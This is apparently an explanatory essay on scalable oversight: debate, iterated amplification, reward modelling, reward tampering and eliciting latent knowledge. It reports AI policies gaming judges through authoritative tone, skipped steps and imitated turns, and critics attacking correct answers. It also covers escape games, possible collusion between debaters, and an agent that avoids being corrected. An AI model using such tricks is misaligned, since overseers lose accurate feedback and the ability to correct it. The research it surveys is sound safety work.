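| Mafia | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Attacker |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Overseer |

Debate's 51.7% is far higher than the other success rates but barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The chances of success also fall as the gap grows. The researchers also point out that a company might have to repeat the process for each new generation of models. If each attempt had a 90% chance of success, the chance of getting through seven generations without a failure would be 48%.

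These figures may be too optimistic. The formula multiplies the chances as if each step were independent, but a mistake at one step could carry over to the next. The researchers also instructed the Houdinis to evade oversight but didn't train them against particular Guards. The Go experiments showed how much difference such training can make.

However, these percentages don't directly estimate how often a human model would fail, because losing one of these games differs from giving a policy a bad reward. A Houdini in Wargames wins by escaping, whereas a policy in training may write many answers that deceive its evaluator before anyone uses it for something important, and people can catch some of them.

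### Does scaling help if the policy targets the evaluator?

One argument against co-scaling comes from the story of evaluation-child. Judging an honest plan may be easier than coming up with it, but the argument is that this advantage disappears when the planner writes plans to exploit what it knows about the evaluator. If you grade plans by how many diamonds they'd produce, and someone as clever as you wants only a high grade, their best plan probably won't be an honest one. On this view, there is no reason for this to change as both of you become smarter, since a smarter planner also understands the grading procedure better.

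In the terms used by Engels and colleagues, this is a claim about who has the advantage when both sides are equally able. If the planner does, adding steps won't help, and improving both sides at the same rate will keep the planner ahead. The four games offer some evidence against the claim as a general rule. In three of them, the overseer gains more from general ability than the attacker does, so making both smarter makes the overseer more likely to win. In Backdoor Code the attacker gains more, because stronger attackers are more likely to produce a flaw that works. They don't hide their flaws better, since the Guards catch working flaws from stronger and weaker attackers about equally often.

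People manage to evaluate proposals from applicants who want something from them. Foundations, for example, know that grant applications are written to win their money, so they check them more carefully. The critics answer that foundations have no choice, because self-interested applicants already exist, but that someone designing an applicant from scratch would be foolish to make it care only about the foundation's verdict. That is a good reason to prefer an agent with better goals, if anyone knows how to build one, but it doesn't show that the foundation's checks are useless.

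An evaluator could also refuse to score any plan that it can't assess safely. The critics reply that deciding to refuse is also a judgment, and a planner could design a plan to get past it, just as an exploit with a modest score got past the cutoff in the earlier worked example. Refusal still has one advantage over scoring, because the developer only loses a good plan when the evaluator refuses by mistake. The evaluator can therefore refuse often if the policy offers plenty of other good plans.

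The capability gap depends heavily on how hard the policy searches. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* counts the compute available for developing an exploit as part of a system's ability to exploit a helper. By this measure, doubling the size of both policy and evaluator doesn't keep them level if the policy also trains for ten times as long against the same evaluator. For policies trained against the reasoning judges, gold scores rose only slowly for hundreds of steps before the sharp increase, so a developer who tested the judges with short training runs would probably have missed it.

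### A better model of the same person

A larger human model may predict people better, but scaling it doesn't improve the judgment of the people whose labels it learns from. A small model of the tired teacher might reject the wrong solution about Randy's pictures by accident, while a larger one would correctly predict that the teacher would pass it, and so pass it too.

A larger reward model improved the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but that doesn't show that it would reduce the damage from mistaken labels, such as when someone picks an answer that only appears to do what they asked. Gao and colleagues describe this as the main limitation of their study.

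In the worked example, suppose one in 10,000 of the policy's answers is an exploit, and nine out of ten of these exploits work only because the human model mispredicts the person. A perfect human model would eliminate those nine, leaving one exploit in 100,000 answers. Developers could then draw about ten times as many samples before the top-scoring answer is usually an exploit. Enlarging the human model further would bring no benefit. If a more capable policy then wrote the remaining kind of exploit ten times as often, the gain would be lost.

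More labels help up to a point. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and larger models didn't need noticeably fewer. The researchers warn that some of their other findings contradict this. Above that number, more comparisons helped every model, and larger models generally improved faster. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't change the gold score, while using four times as many different comparisons raised it substantially. A larger human model can therefore benefit from extra labels, but people have to supply them. If people consistently make the same mistake, more labels will only teach the model that mistake more reliably.

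Developers can raise this limit by paying experts, giving people more time or letting AI systems help them examine an answer. A strong model may also learn to judge better than the people who labelled its training data, which is the hope behind weak-to-strong supervision. But both approaches require more than keeping the human model's parameter count level with the policy's.

### Why would planning improve but not supervision?

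Some alignment researchers think that critics of AI supervision take the capability gap for granted. In one sceptic's scenario, people and a supervising AI can judge plans that extend one day ahead. The planning AI then becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes a harmful long-term plan. The supervisor approves it because it has learned only about short plans.

A defender of AI supervision replied that the planner hasn't carried out any plans that take years either, so it must have learned to make them some other way. Perhaps it learned to reason from general principles, or to chain many short predictions together. Whatever the method, the supervisor could presumably learn to judge long plans in the same way. The sceptic has to explain why an ability would carry over to new situations in the planner but not in the supervisor.

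The sceptic suggested that the planner learns by trying things in the real world. It might look up ten teaching methods and discover that only the last one works. But the supervisor can learn from the same attempts and their results. In the defender's simplest design, the two are parts of a single network and train on the same data. The planner learns to propose plans that people will rate highly, and the supervisor learns to answer people's questions about what a plan would do. The people who rate the plans can use those answers.

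The sceptic then worried that the planner may come to rely on notes, tools and other AI systems outside the network, until the network that people supervise does only a small part of the thinking. The defender replied that the supervisor can judge whether using a tool is a good idea before the planner uses it, and that the supervisor and the planner both see the result. The defender added that if the planner might build a successor it can't control, that only moves the original problem to the next system, and someone still has to explain what makes the problem hard at any particular step.

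The defender's question is a good answer to the bare claim that policies will outgrow their evaluators. If a policy and its evaluator come from the same kind of model and learn from the same events, there is no obvious reason for the evaluator to know less about the world. The reasoning-judge experiment doesn't refute this, because its policies and judges were separate models that trained on different data. The defender requires only that the supervisor's answers be at least as accurate as the planner's own unstated beliefs, which is close to the condition jessicat proposed for informed oversight.

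However, the planner and the supervisor learn what counts as success in different ways. The planner learns from its score, which can be computed for any plan, including one that nobody understands. The supervisor is supposed to learn whether its answers are true, but the people assessing them can tell only when they can check. If they ask whether a ten-year plan would leave humans in control, they may reward an answer that sounds right. The supervisor could then learn everything the planner knows about the next ten years and still give the answer that people expect. The defender recognizes this problem and concentrates on cases in which the planner understands what a plan would do, but the supervisor doesn't use that understanding in its answers.

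## Using the policy's own skill to help the evaluator

If a policy understands things that its evaluator doesn't, a developer can try to use that understanding to help the evaluator. The simplest way is to have a copy of the policy help with the judging. The copy is as capable as the policy and improves with it. The human model still gives the verdict, so the policy isn't simply grading itself. The human model no longer has to find the policy's mistakes alone, as long as it can recognize them when the copy points them out.

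### Splitting up the question

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed an early version of this idea, called *iterated amplification*. A person who can't answer a question splits it into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of the AI and combines the answers. The AI then trains to produce the combined answer in one step. For the problem about Randy's pictures, the tired teacher could ask one copy how many pictures Quincy drew and another what 5, 8 and 28 add up to.

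At first the AI answers at random, so the person gets only easy questions right, and the AI learns to answer those. Its answers then help the person with slightly harder questions. This can continue as long as a person with several copies of the AI does better than one copy alone.

The scheme already includes a human model, a second network that saves the person's time by learning to predict which subquestions they would ask and how they would combine the answers. In the experiments, this network needed tens of thousands of examples, while learning the tasks directly from correct answers took tens of millions. But developers can't freeze the network, because the answers it combines keep changing as the AI improves.

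The experiments used five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and a handwritten program took the person's place. The AI learned almost as quickly as it did when trained on correct answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show people can split up real problems in the same way. The AI also learned by imitating the combined answers, which gives it little incentive to exploit anyone. The researchers suspect that many important applications would instead train the AI to maximize a reward based on those answers, and that would bring the incentive back.

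Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modeling*, in which AI assistants help a person score an agent's work. Someone judging a fantasy novel might have assistants that summarize the plot, check the grammar and assess how the characters develop. Each assistant learns a simpler task from human feedback, and agents from one stage help people evaluate the agents of the next. The person has to make sure the assistants cover everything that matters, because the new agent may do anything with an aspect nobody checks. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the assistants' small mistakes grow into larger ones in the agents they help train.

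### Debate as a training game

Both schemes rely on someone asking the right questions. *Debate* instead rewards an AI for finding whatever is wrong. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the original version, a zero-sum game between two AI agents. Each agent answers a question, the two take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the winner.

Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of the passport, but can easily decide whether two weeks is soon enough.

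A debate can also settle questions that are far too large for the judge to check alone. Suppose Alice claims that there are 82,030 prime numbers below 1,048,576, when there are really 82,025. The judge can't count them, but can ask Alice how many are in each half of the range. Her two numbers have to add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob points it out. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. After 20 splits she is making a false claim about a single number, which the judge can test. The judge has done 20 additions and one test, instead of about a million tests.

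More generally, Irving and colleagues prove that if the debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. A judge who checks a single proposed answer, with no opponent to challenge it, can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. They call this an analogy, since real models don't play perfectly. For example, if Bob can't tell which half of Alice's count is wrong, he can't show the judge that her total is false.

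"AI safety via debate" rests its proposal on the empirical claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. It expects a human model to judge most of the debates, because people's time is expensive. The paper argues that this model doesn't have to be as smart as the debaters, since judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. If that assumption holds, the argument directly answers the objection about the capability gap.

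"AI Safety via Debate" tested the method on images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small frozen network, saw only six pixels of each image. With random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, an honest debater and a liar each named a digit and took turns revealing pixels, and the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The judge's errors on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the successful lies were concentrated on a few confusions, such as passing off a 4 as a 9, so even here the liar had found the judge's systematic errors. The experiment tested an advantage in information rather than reasoning, since the debaters could see the whole image.

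### Training against a frozen maths judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate with a large language model on the competition-style maths problems described earlier. Their policy is in the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The frozen judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solves about 66% of the problems on its own.

The policy first acts as a *generator*, which reasons in private and writes a solution. A copy of the same network then acts as a *critic*, which reads the solution, reasons in private and writes a short critique. The critic's purpose is to make the training signal more accurate. The judge reads both the solution and the critique and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favor, $r$, and the critic's is $1 - r$. Both roles train the shared network, but after training the developers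 keep only the generator's first answer.

The baseline is the same training without a critic. The judge's reward kept rising, while the share of correct answers peaked early and then fell. The judge also became less reliable, which Kenton and colleagues measure with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC} = (a - f)\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{p(1-p)}}$$

Here $a$ is the share of correct solutions the judge accepts, $f$ is the share of wrong solutions it accepts, $q$ is the share of all solutions that are correct, and $p$ is the share of all solutions the judge accepts. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that guesses scores about 0.

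In a made-up example, a judge scores 100 solutions, 70 of them correct. If it accepts 65 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones, its MCC is 0.63. If the policy learns to be more persuasive without getting more answers right, the judge might accept all 70 correct solutions and 25 of the 30 wrong ones. The acceptance rate would then rise from 75% to 95%, while the MCC would fall to 0.35.

With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling. On problems held out from training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% for the baseline and 74.7% for debate. Training on verified answers instead of the judge's votes reached 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered

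$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} = \frac{2.1}{4.7} \approx 45\%$$

of the gap between training on the judge's votes and training on the truth.

That percentage makes a two-point gain sound large, and it depends on a single training run with verified answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so they couldn't reliably stop training at the baseline's 72.6%. With debate, training for too long reduces accuracy much less.

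The baseline policy's tricks were mostly about presentation. It wrote in an authoritative tone, skipped steps and inserted text that imitated other participants in the exchange. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included such imitations. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the policy still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but it didn't develop the other tricks.

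Fooling the judge also seems to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the policy trained on verified answers, its reward was much lower on held-out problems than on training problems, but the difference was much smaller when it trained on the judge's votes. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge makes similar errors on all kinds of questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to each question.

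They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The baseline policy exploited this judge faster than the standard one. Adding a critic helped, and letting the generator reply to the critic helped more. With the reply, the policy's accuracy nearly matched what it achieved under debate with the standard judge, so the policy's skill had made up for much of what the judge had lost. In preliminary tests, a reply did not help the standard judge, probably because a single critique already kept it reliable.

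The researchers also tried instructing the generator to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower, but training overrode the instruction and brought its peak accuracy close to the usual level, with or without a critic. They call this a mild test because an instruction is easier to override than a goal the policy has learned.

### The critic can exploit the judge too

Opposed rewards don't make the critic honest, because its reward goes up whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. Kenton and colleagues usually told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway and behaved just like a critic told to argue against every solution.

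The critic also has the advantage of going second, so it can adapt its attack to the solution, while the generator has to write something that will survive any attack. In preliminary runs with no length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments, and the policy's accuracy collapsed.

Why this ruins training is easiest to see with a little algebra. If the judge accepts a share $a$ of correct solutions and a share $f$ of wrong ones, as before, a policy that gets a share $q$ of its answers right has an average reward of

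$$f + q(a - f)$$

so getting one more percentage point of answers right is worth $a - f$ percentage points of reward. If the critic always wins, $a$ and $f$ are both 0 and a better answer earns nothing extra. If a baseline policy can talk the judge into accepting anything, $a$ and $f$ are both 1 and the result is the same.

Kenton and colleagues restrained the critic by penalizing critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, but did not limit the length of its private reasoning. The limits worked, but a critic with 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error to a judge that needs a full explanation. The critic also still tried tricks such as emphatic formatting and complaints about the problem's wording. With the weakened judge, it often made false claims about the solution's contents. The researchers think that, with current models, debate training will by default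 lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

Kenton and colleagues compare their experiment with a similar one from about the same time, in which the critic did exploit the judge. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen policy solved easier maths problems, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged the debates. The critic learned to condemn nearly every solution in harsh language, sometimes after agreeing with it, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In the longer version of the debate, where the generator replied to the critique and the critic then responded, the judge's agreement with the truth dropped sharply after about 50 training steps. A much stronger judge slowed this but did not prevent it.

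Yet the policy's accuracy kept rising, and it ended up higher than without a critic. The algebra shows how this is possible. If harsh critiques lower $a$ from 0.9 to 0.3 and $f$ from 0.3 to 0.1, the judge is wrong about most correct solutions, but a correct solution still earns more on average than a wrong one. The policy can keep learning mathematics from a judge that nobody should trust for a verdict. (Those figures are invented, and the experiment's curves come from a single run.)

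Kenton and colleagues suggest that the difference between the two experiments comes partly from the problems. The other policy could already solve most of its problems, so the researchers had limited the length of its reasoning to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues' policy still had a lot to learn about both solving problems and criticizing solutions.

A policy that can tell whether a solution is correct may still have trouble convincing the judge, which limits how much it can help as a critic. Kenton and colleagues trained the critic separately, using the answer key. It learned to assess solutions well when rewarded for saying whether they were correct, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were either too inconsistent for the critic to learn from or too hard to change.

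### What makes the help usable

The capability gap in Kenton and colleagues' experiment was small, since the policy solved about 75% of the problems at its best and the judge about 66%. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested some much larger gaps, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. Without training any models, they measured how well a judge labelled a stronger model's answers after either a debate or *consultancy*, in which the stronger model defends its own answer and nobody criticizes it.

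The table's last column shows the change in the judge's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct answers and wrong ones.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Stronger model solves | Judge solves | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
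| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (could be chance) |

Debate helped in the two pairings with the widest gaps in solving ability, so a wide gap doesn't prevent a judge from benefiting. But those pairings also used a different task and more capable models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gap. Debate helped mainly by reducing how often the judge accepted wrong answers. In training, this error matters more than rejecting correct answers because it rewards the policy for bad work.

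Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps only when it is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says. In the two pairings without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also checked less once a critic was present. The gpt-oss judge worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16 to 31% under debate, where it treated the critique as testimony to summarize.

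The same researchers later added maths problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) and concluded that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of capability. So an evaluator can be less capable than the policy, but not so weak that it only repeats what it reads. This fits with Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge, which was still a fairly capable model but no longer had room to reason.

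It's less clear whether the critic has to improve along with the policy. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-n as a substitute for training because it takes less compute. A Claude model wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged them. On programming problems with no critic, choosing solutions by the judge's score raised the score but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic fixed this. But choosing the most damaging critiques made no detectable difference to the chosen solutions' accuracy. Adding a reply from the generator raised accuracy on programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs.

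If a fixed critic is enough, debate doesn't depend on the policy's growing skill. But Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline, and they conclude that training the critic alongside the generator is essential. Their result may differ from Arcadia Alignment's because of the amount of optimization. Arcadia Alignment's main experiments covered only 28 questions, and the best of 20 solutions is only about 2 nats from the original policy. A fixed critic might fail later, once the generator has trained long enough to adapt to it.

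Some older evidence suggests that training debaters helps the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges answered questions about a text they couldn't see, and training the debaters raised the judges' accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training consultants brought no such gain. But judges did nearly as well when two consultants argued for opposite answers without reading each other's arguments, so much of the benefit may have come from hearing both sides rather than from one side refuting the other.

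### Human models as judges of debates

Debate could keep a human model from reproducing human errors, which making the model larger can't do. A perfect model of the tired teacher passes the wrong total for Randy's pictures, because the teacher would. But if a critic writes that 5, 8 and 28 add up to 41, the teacher would probably check the sum and fail the solution, so an accurate model would too.

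This works only if people change their minds for good reasons, and the evidence that they do is mixed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser, even when they started with strong beliefs. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested simpler kinds of help and found no overall advantage, though reading arguments for both answers did help people when the AI was wrong. In a second study, people who researched the AI's answers online became more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong, and an accurate model of those people would reproduce that misplaced confidence.

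The human model also has to respond to arguments as people do. In the COVID-19 study, LLM judges given human personas were more accurate than the human judges, which makes them better evaluators of those claims but imperfect predictors of people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a more worrying difference. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. A human model built from a weaker LLM might therefore mispredict people in the debates where a good critique would have changed their minds.

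Training the human model on real people's verdicts would help, but those verdicts would come from debates between the current debaters. As the critic develops new kinds of argument, a frozen human model has to extrapolate how people would react to them. Updating the model with fresh verdicts would again let the policy influence the people who supply them, though the two debaters would at least push them in opposite directions.

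Tasks without checkable answers create further difficulties. A maths critic can point to one line for the judge to recompute, but a debate about whether a research plan is promising may end in a prediction or a matter of taste, which the judge can't check by calculation. Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive or flattering arguments may be harder to tell from sound ones in such cases. On the other hand, their maths judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, so even after finding a flaw in the reasoning, it might still have had to solve the whole problem. A judge of research plans could mark down a plan for a single flaw, which may suit debate better.

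The method also assumes that both players try to win. The Google DeepMind team note that two copies of an already misaligned policy could instead cooperate to fool the judge. They propose starting debate training before a policy is misaligned enough to do this, while opposed rewards can still discourage cooperation.

The same team plans to extend debate to tasks without an answer key, possibly using a stronger LLM judge in place of the ground truth. This would catch tricks that work only on the weaker judge, but it could miss tricks that work on both, like the deception described earlier that fooled both a reasoning judge and the gold judge.

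## Evaluating outcomes with the policy's own world model

A policy that plans has a *world model*, which predicts what will happen if the policy takes a given action. Developers could use it to predict the result of each plan, and have the human model score only how good that result would be. This is more direct than debate, where the policy's knowledge reaches the human model only through arguments, which can mislead.

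Evaluating outcomes with the policy's own world model would make the capability gap matter less if the policy is ahead mainly in predicting what will happen. For example, a person who lacks the engineering knowledge to predict that a bridge will collapse can still judge that the collapse would be bad.

### Two ways to misjudge a plan

Scoring a plan involves two separate judgments. The evaluator estimates the probability $P_E(o)$ of each possible outcome $o$, and it gives that outcome a value $V_E(o)$. The score is the sum of the products. If the true probabilities and values are $P(o)$ and $V(o)$, the score exceeds the plan's true value by

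$$\sum_o \left[P_E(o) - P(o)\right] V_E(o) \; + \; \sum_o P(o)\left[V_E(o) - V(o)\right]$$

The first sum comes from wrong predictions and the second from wrong valuations. Using the policy's world model is meant to remove the first.

Suppose a policy proposes two ways to repair a bridge. Plan A is a quick weld that has a 90% chance of hiding a fault. A hidden fault is worth −10 and a sound repair +5. Plan B replaces the whole beam and is certain to be worth 3. The evaluator believes that the weld hides a fault only 10% of the time, so it scores plan A at

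$$0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times (-10) = 3.5$$

and picks it. With the policy's own estimate, the score is

$$0.1 \times 5 + 0.9 \times (-10) = -8.5$$

and plan B wins easily.

Plan A scores higher than plan B whenever the evaluator puts the chance of a fault below 2/15, or about 13%. A policy that can influence the evaluator's estimate therefore only has to make the weld sound fairly safe for plan A to score higher. If the estimate comes from the world model instead, persuasive wording does not change the score.

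We can add plan C, which hands the bridge's upkeep to an automated system that nobody else will be able to repair or replace. The evaluator and the policy both correctly predict this outcome, but the human model's training data included nothing like it. The human model scores the outcome at 8, as if it were free maintenance, but a person who understood it would value it at −6.

| Plan | True value | Score with the evaluator's predictions | Score with the policy's predictions |
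|---|---|---|---|
| A: quick weld | −8.5 | 3.5 | −8.5 |
| B: new beam | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C: automated upkeep | −6 | 8 | 8 |

Plan C wins either way. Better predictions don't help, because the evaluator's mistake is about what the outcome is worth.

Better predictions can even lead the evaluator to choose a worse plan. Suppose the policy offers only plans B and C, and the evaluator wrongly believes that plan C has a 30% chance of working and will otherwise change nothing. It scores plan C at 2.4 and picks plan B, which is the right choice. With the policy's accurate prediction, it scores plan C at 8 and picks that instead, because its low estimate of C's chances no longer offsets how much it overrates C's outcome.

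So the proposal only partly answers the objection about the capability gap. A more capable policy can bring about outcomes that nobody has considered, and a human model has had the least chance to learn to value those outcomes.

### Scoring predicted futures

The idea of scoring predicted outcomes grew out of a different problem, reward tampering. A standard reinforcement learning agent tries to maximize the reward it will receive, so if it can tamper with whatever issues the reward, that may be its best plan. In 2011 Daniel Dewey described *observation-utility* agents, which score predicted futures with their current utility function. If such an agent considers rewriting its utility function, it scores that plan with the original version, so the higher ratings it would give itself afterwards don't affect its choice. The agent can also be uncertain about the right utility function and learn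 more about it from evidence.

This removes the incentive to rewrite the evaluator for higher ratings, but the policy can still benefit from exploiting the evaluator's errors. Evaluation-child found the blackboard trick even though he, too, judged his plans with his present model of his mother.

Dewey's utility function applies to a history of actions and observations, so designers need only the agent's predictions of what its sensors will show. But sensor readings can be misleading. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski imagines a system that has learned from examples to recognize when it has built a bridge. The system could get a high score by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. Designers can add this trick to the training data as a bad example, but they can't think of every trick in advance. The agent also keeps learning while the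 part that recognizes bridges stays fixed.

Hibbard (2012) instead defined utility in terms of the agent's learned model of its environment. The utility function then depends on the bridge in the model rather than on pictures of one, so the video adds no utility if the model represents it as a video. But before the agent has learned its model, designers have to describe which parts of it the utility function should use. Hibbard accepts that these descriptions build in assumptions about the environment and so won't suit every environment, but expects them to work for agents that people design to act in the physical world.

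Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse both ideas with causal diagrams. They call the first one *current-reward-function optimization*. If $S_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ stands for the reward function's settings at that time, a standard agent planning at time $k$ maximizes

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

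while a current-reward agent maximizes

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

In their example, an agent on a grid is supposed to push diamonds into a goal area, but its initial settings reward rocks instead. Visiting the user corrects the settings, and the agent can also change them itself by stepping on certain squares. A standard agent changes the settings to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. A current-reward agent that foresees how new settings would change its later behaviour avoids the user and collects rocks. A current-reward agent that ignores such changes when it plans doesn't avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds, as intended.

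The agent that collects rocks never changes its own settings, but it stops the user from correcting them, which Everitt and colleagues count as a form of tampering. It also pursues a reward function that was wrong from the start, as a policy would if its human model overvalued plan C. Everitt and colleagues state that their methods do not solve the problem of specifying a good reward function.

In this first example, the reward function has direct access to the true state of the grid. In a second version, it has only the agent's observations, and the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera. The remedy, following Hibbard, is to apply the reward function to the agent's *belief state*, its internal summary of everything it has seen. Taping a picture to the camera needn't change the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are.

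| Proposal | What gets scored | What designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Dewey's observation-utility agent | Predicted actions and observations | Predictions of what the sensors will show |
| Hibbard's model-based utility | Parts of the learned model | A description that picks out the right parts |
| Everitt and colleagues' current-reward agent | Simulated future states | Access to the states themselves |
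| The belief-based version | The agent's belief state | A correct reading of that state |

The last requirement is hard to meet because a belief state is only a list of numbers. Suppose the first number in the policy's belief state is the chance of a hidden fault and the second is the chance of a sound repair. For plan A, the list is (0.9, 0.1). After more training, the two numbers might switch positions. A frozen evaluator that still reads them in the old order would treat a 90% chance of a fault as a 90% chance of a sound repair. It would score plan A at 3.5, the same as before anyone consulted the policy.

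The belief state may also lack the information altogether. When a world model learns by predicting observations, tracking a fault that no inspection, sensor or collapse will ever reveal does not improve its predictions. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the reward function could give reward only when the agent's history makes it clear that the task is complete, which would encourage the agent to produce evidence.

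### Getting an honest answer out of the world model

Nobody knows in advance which of a large network's internal numbers, if any, represent the chance of a hidden fault. One way to find out is to train a second network, a *reporter*, to read the policy's internal state and answer questions in ordinary language. Developers would train it on cases where people know the answer, then ask it about cases where people don't. A working reporter would also give the overseer the information it lacks in informed oversight.

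Christiano, Cotra and Xu analysed this plan in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through cameras. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with a camera so that the picture looks normal, the AI may know that the diamond is gone while the people don't. When they ask the reporter whether the diamond is still there, it could act as a *direct translator*, which says what the AI knows, or as a *human simulator*, which works out what a person watching the footage would believe and says that. The two give the same answer whenever the person would be right.

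Training may favour the simulator over the translator. Suppose inspectors label 1,000 bridge repairs as sound or faulty and miss 20 hidden faults. A perfect translator agrees with 980 of the labels, while a perfect simulator of the inspectors agrees with all 1,000. If the inspectors leave out every case they might get wrong, both reporters match every label, and the result depends on which one the network learns more easily. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider several ways to favour the translator, such as preferring simpler or faster reporters, but for each one they describe a situation in which training could still produce the simulator. For instance, if the world model uses concepts very unlike human ones, translating it may be more complicated than simulating a person.

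If the reporter is a simulator, it puts plan A's chance of a fault at 10%, because that's what people would estimate. The human model then scores the plan at 3.5, and the evaluator picks the wrong plan even though the policy's world model included the fault.

"Stable Pointers to Value II" describes an earlier form of the problem. A classifier that reads the learned model might learn the intended definition of bridge-building, or it might learn "the situations that people labelled as bridge-building in this training set". The second definition always fits the labels at least as well as the first. No extra bad example can rule it out, because nobody can label the same example both good and bad. Demski suggests asking people about imaginary worlds in which nobody is labelling anything, since the two definitions would disagree there. But the AI would first have to describe those worlds in terms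 that people understand, which is another translation problem.

Even an honest reporter might have no good answer. *The Pointers Problem* argues that human values depend on variables in people's own models of the world. Someone may care whether a bridge is "safe", while the policy's world model tracks stresses in thousands of parts and has no variable that exactly matches "safe". People then have to decide which combinations of stresses count as safe, so they are again judging unfamiliar situations.

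### Correcting for what the person believed

Developers could also accept that people's labels contain mistakes and try to infer what people believed when they gave those labels. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, return to the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. If we know that a person thought the hand was holding the ball, we can infer from their approval that they like grasping. Training can then reward grasping the ball instead of holding the hand in front of it.

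They describe each piece of behaviour by its *features*, such as grasping, which can be present to different degrees. A person's rating is

$$\text{rating} = \sum_f b_f\, r_f$$

where $b_f$ is how strongly the person believes feature $f$ is present and $r_f$ is how much they like it. The behaviour's true value uses the same $r_f$ with the actual strengths in place of $b_f$.

For plan A, treat "sound repair" and "hidden fault" as the features and their probabilities as the strengths. A person rates the plan at 3.5 while believing that the repair has a 90% chance of being sound, so

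$$0.9\, r_{\text{sound}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{fault}} = 3.5$$

This equation has many solutions. Suppose the same person rates another plan at −2.5, correctly believing that its chances are even:

$$0.5\, r_{\text{sound}} + 0.5\, r_{\text{fault}} = -2.5$$

The two ratings together imply a value of 5 for a sound repair and −10 for a fault. With the real probabilities, plan A is worth −8.5, even though the rater liked it. Someone who wrongly assumed that the rater knew about the 90% chance of a fault would instead infer −10 for a sound repair and 5 for a fault.

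Lang and Forré prove that ratings fully determine the person's values if the person's beliefs about everything they rate span, in the linear algebra sense, all the combinations of features that can occur. Otherwise some ambiguity can remain. For example, if nobody has rated a plan that they believed would lead to plan C's outcome, none of the equations contains the value of that outcome. The method also assumes that the person's likes and dislikes are correct, so it corrects for mistaken beliefs but not for mistaken values.

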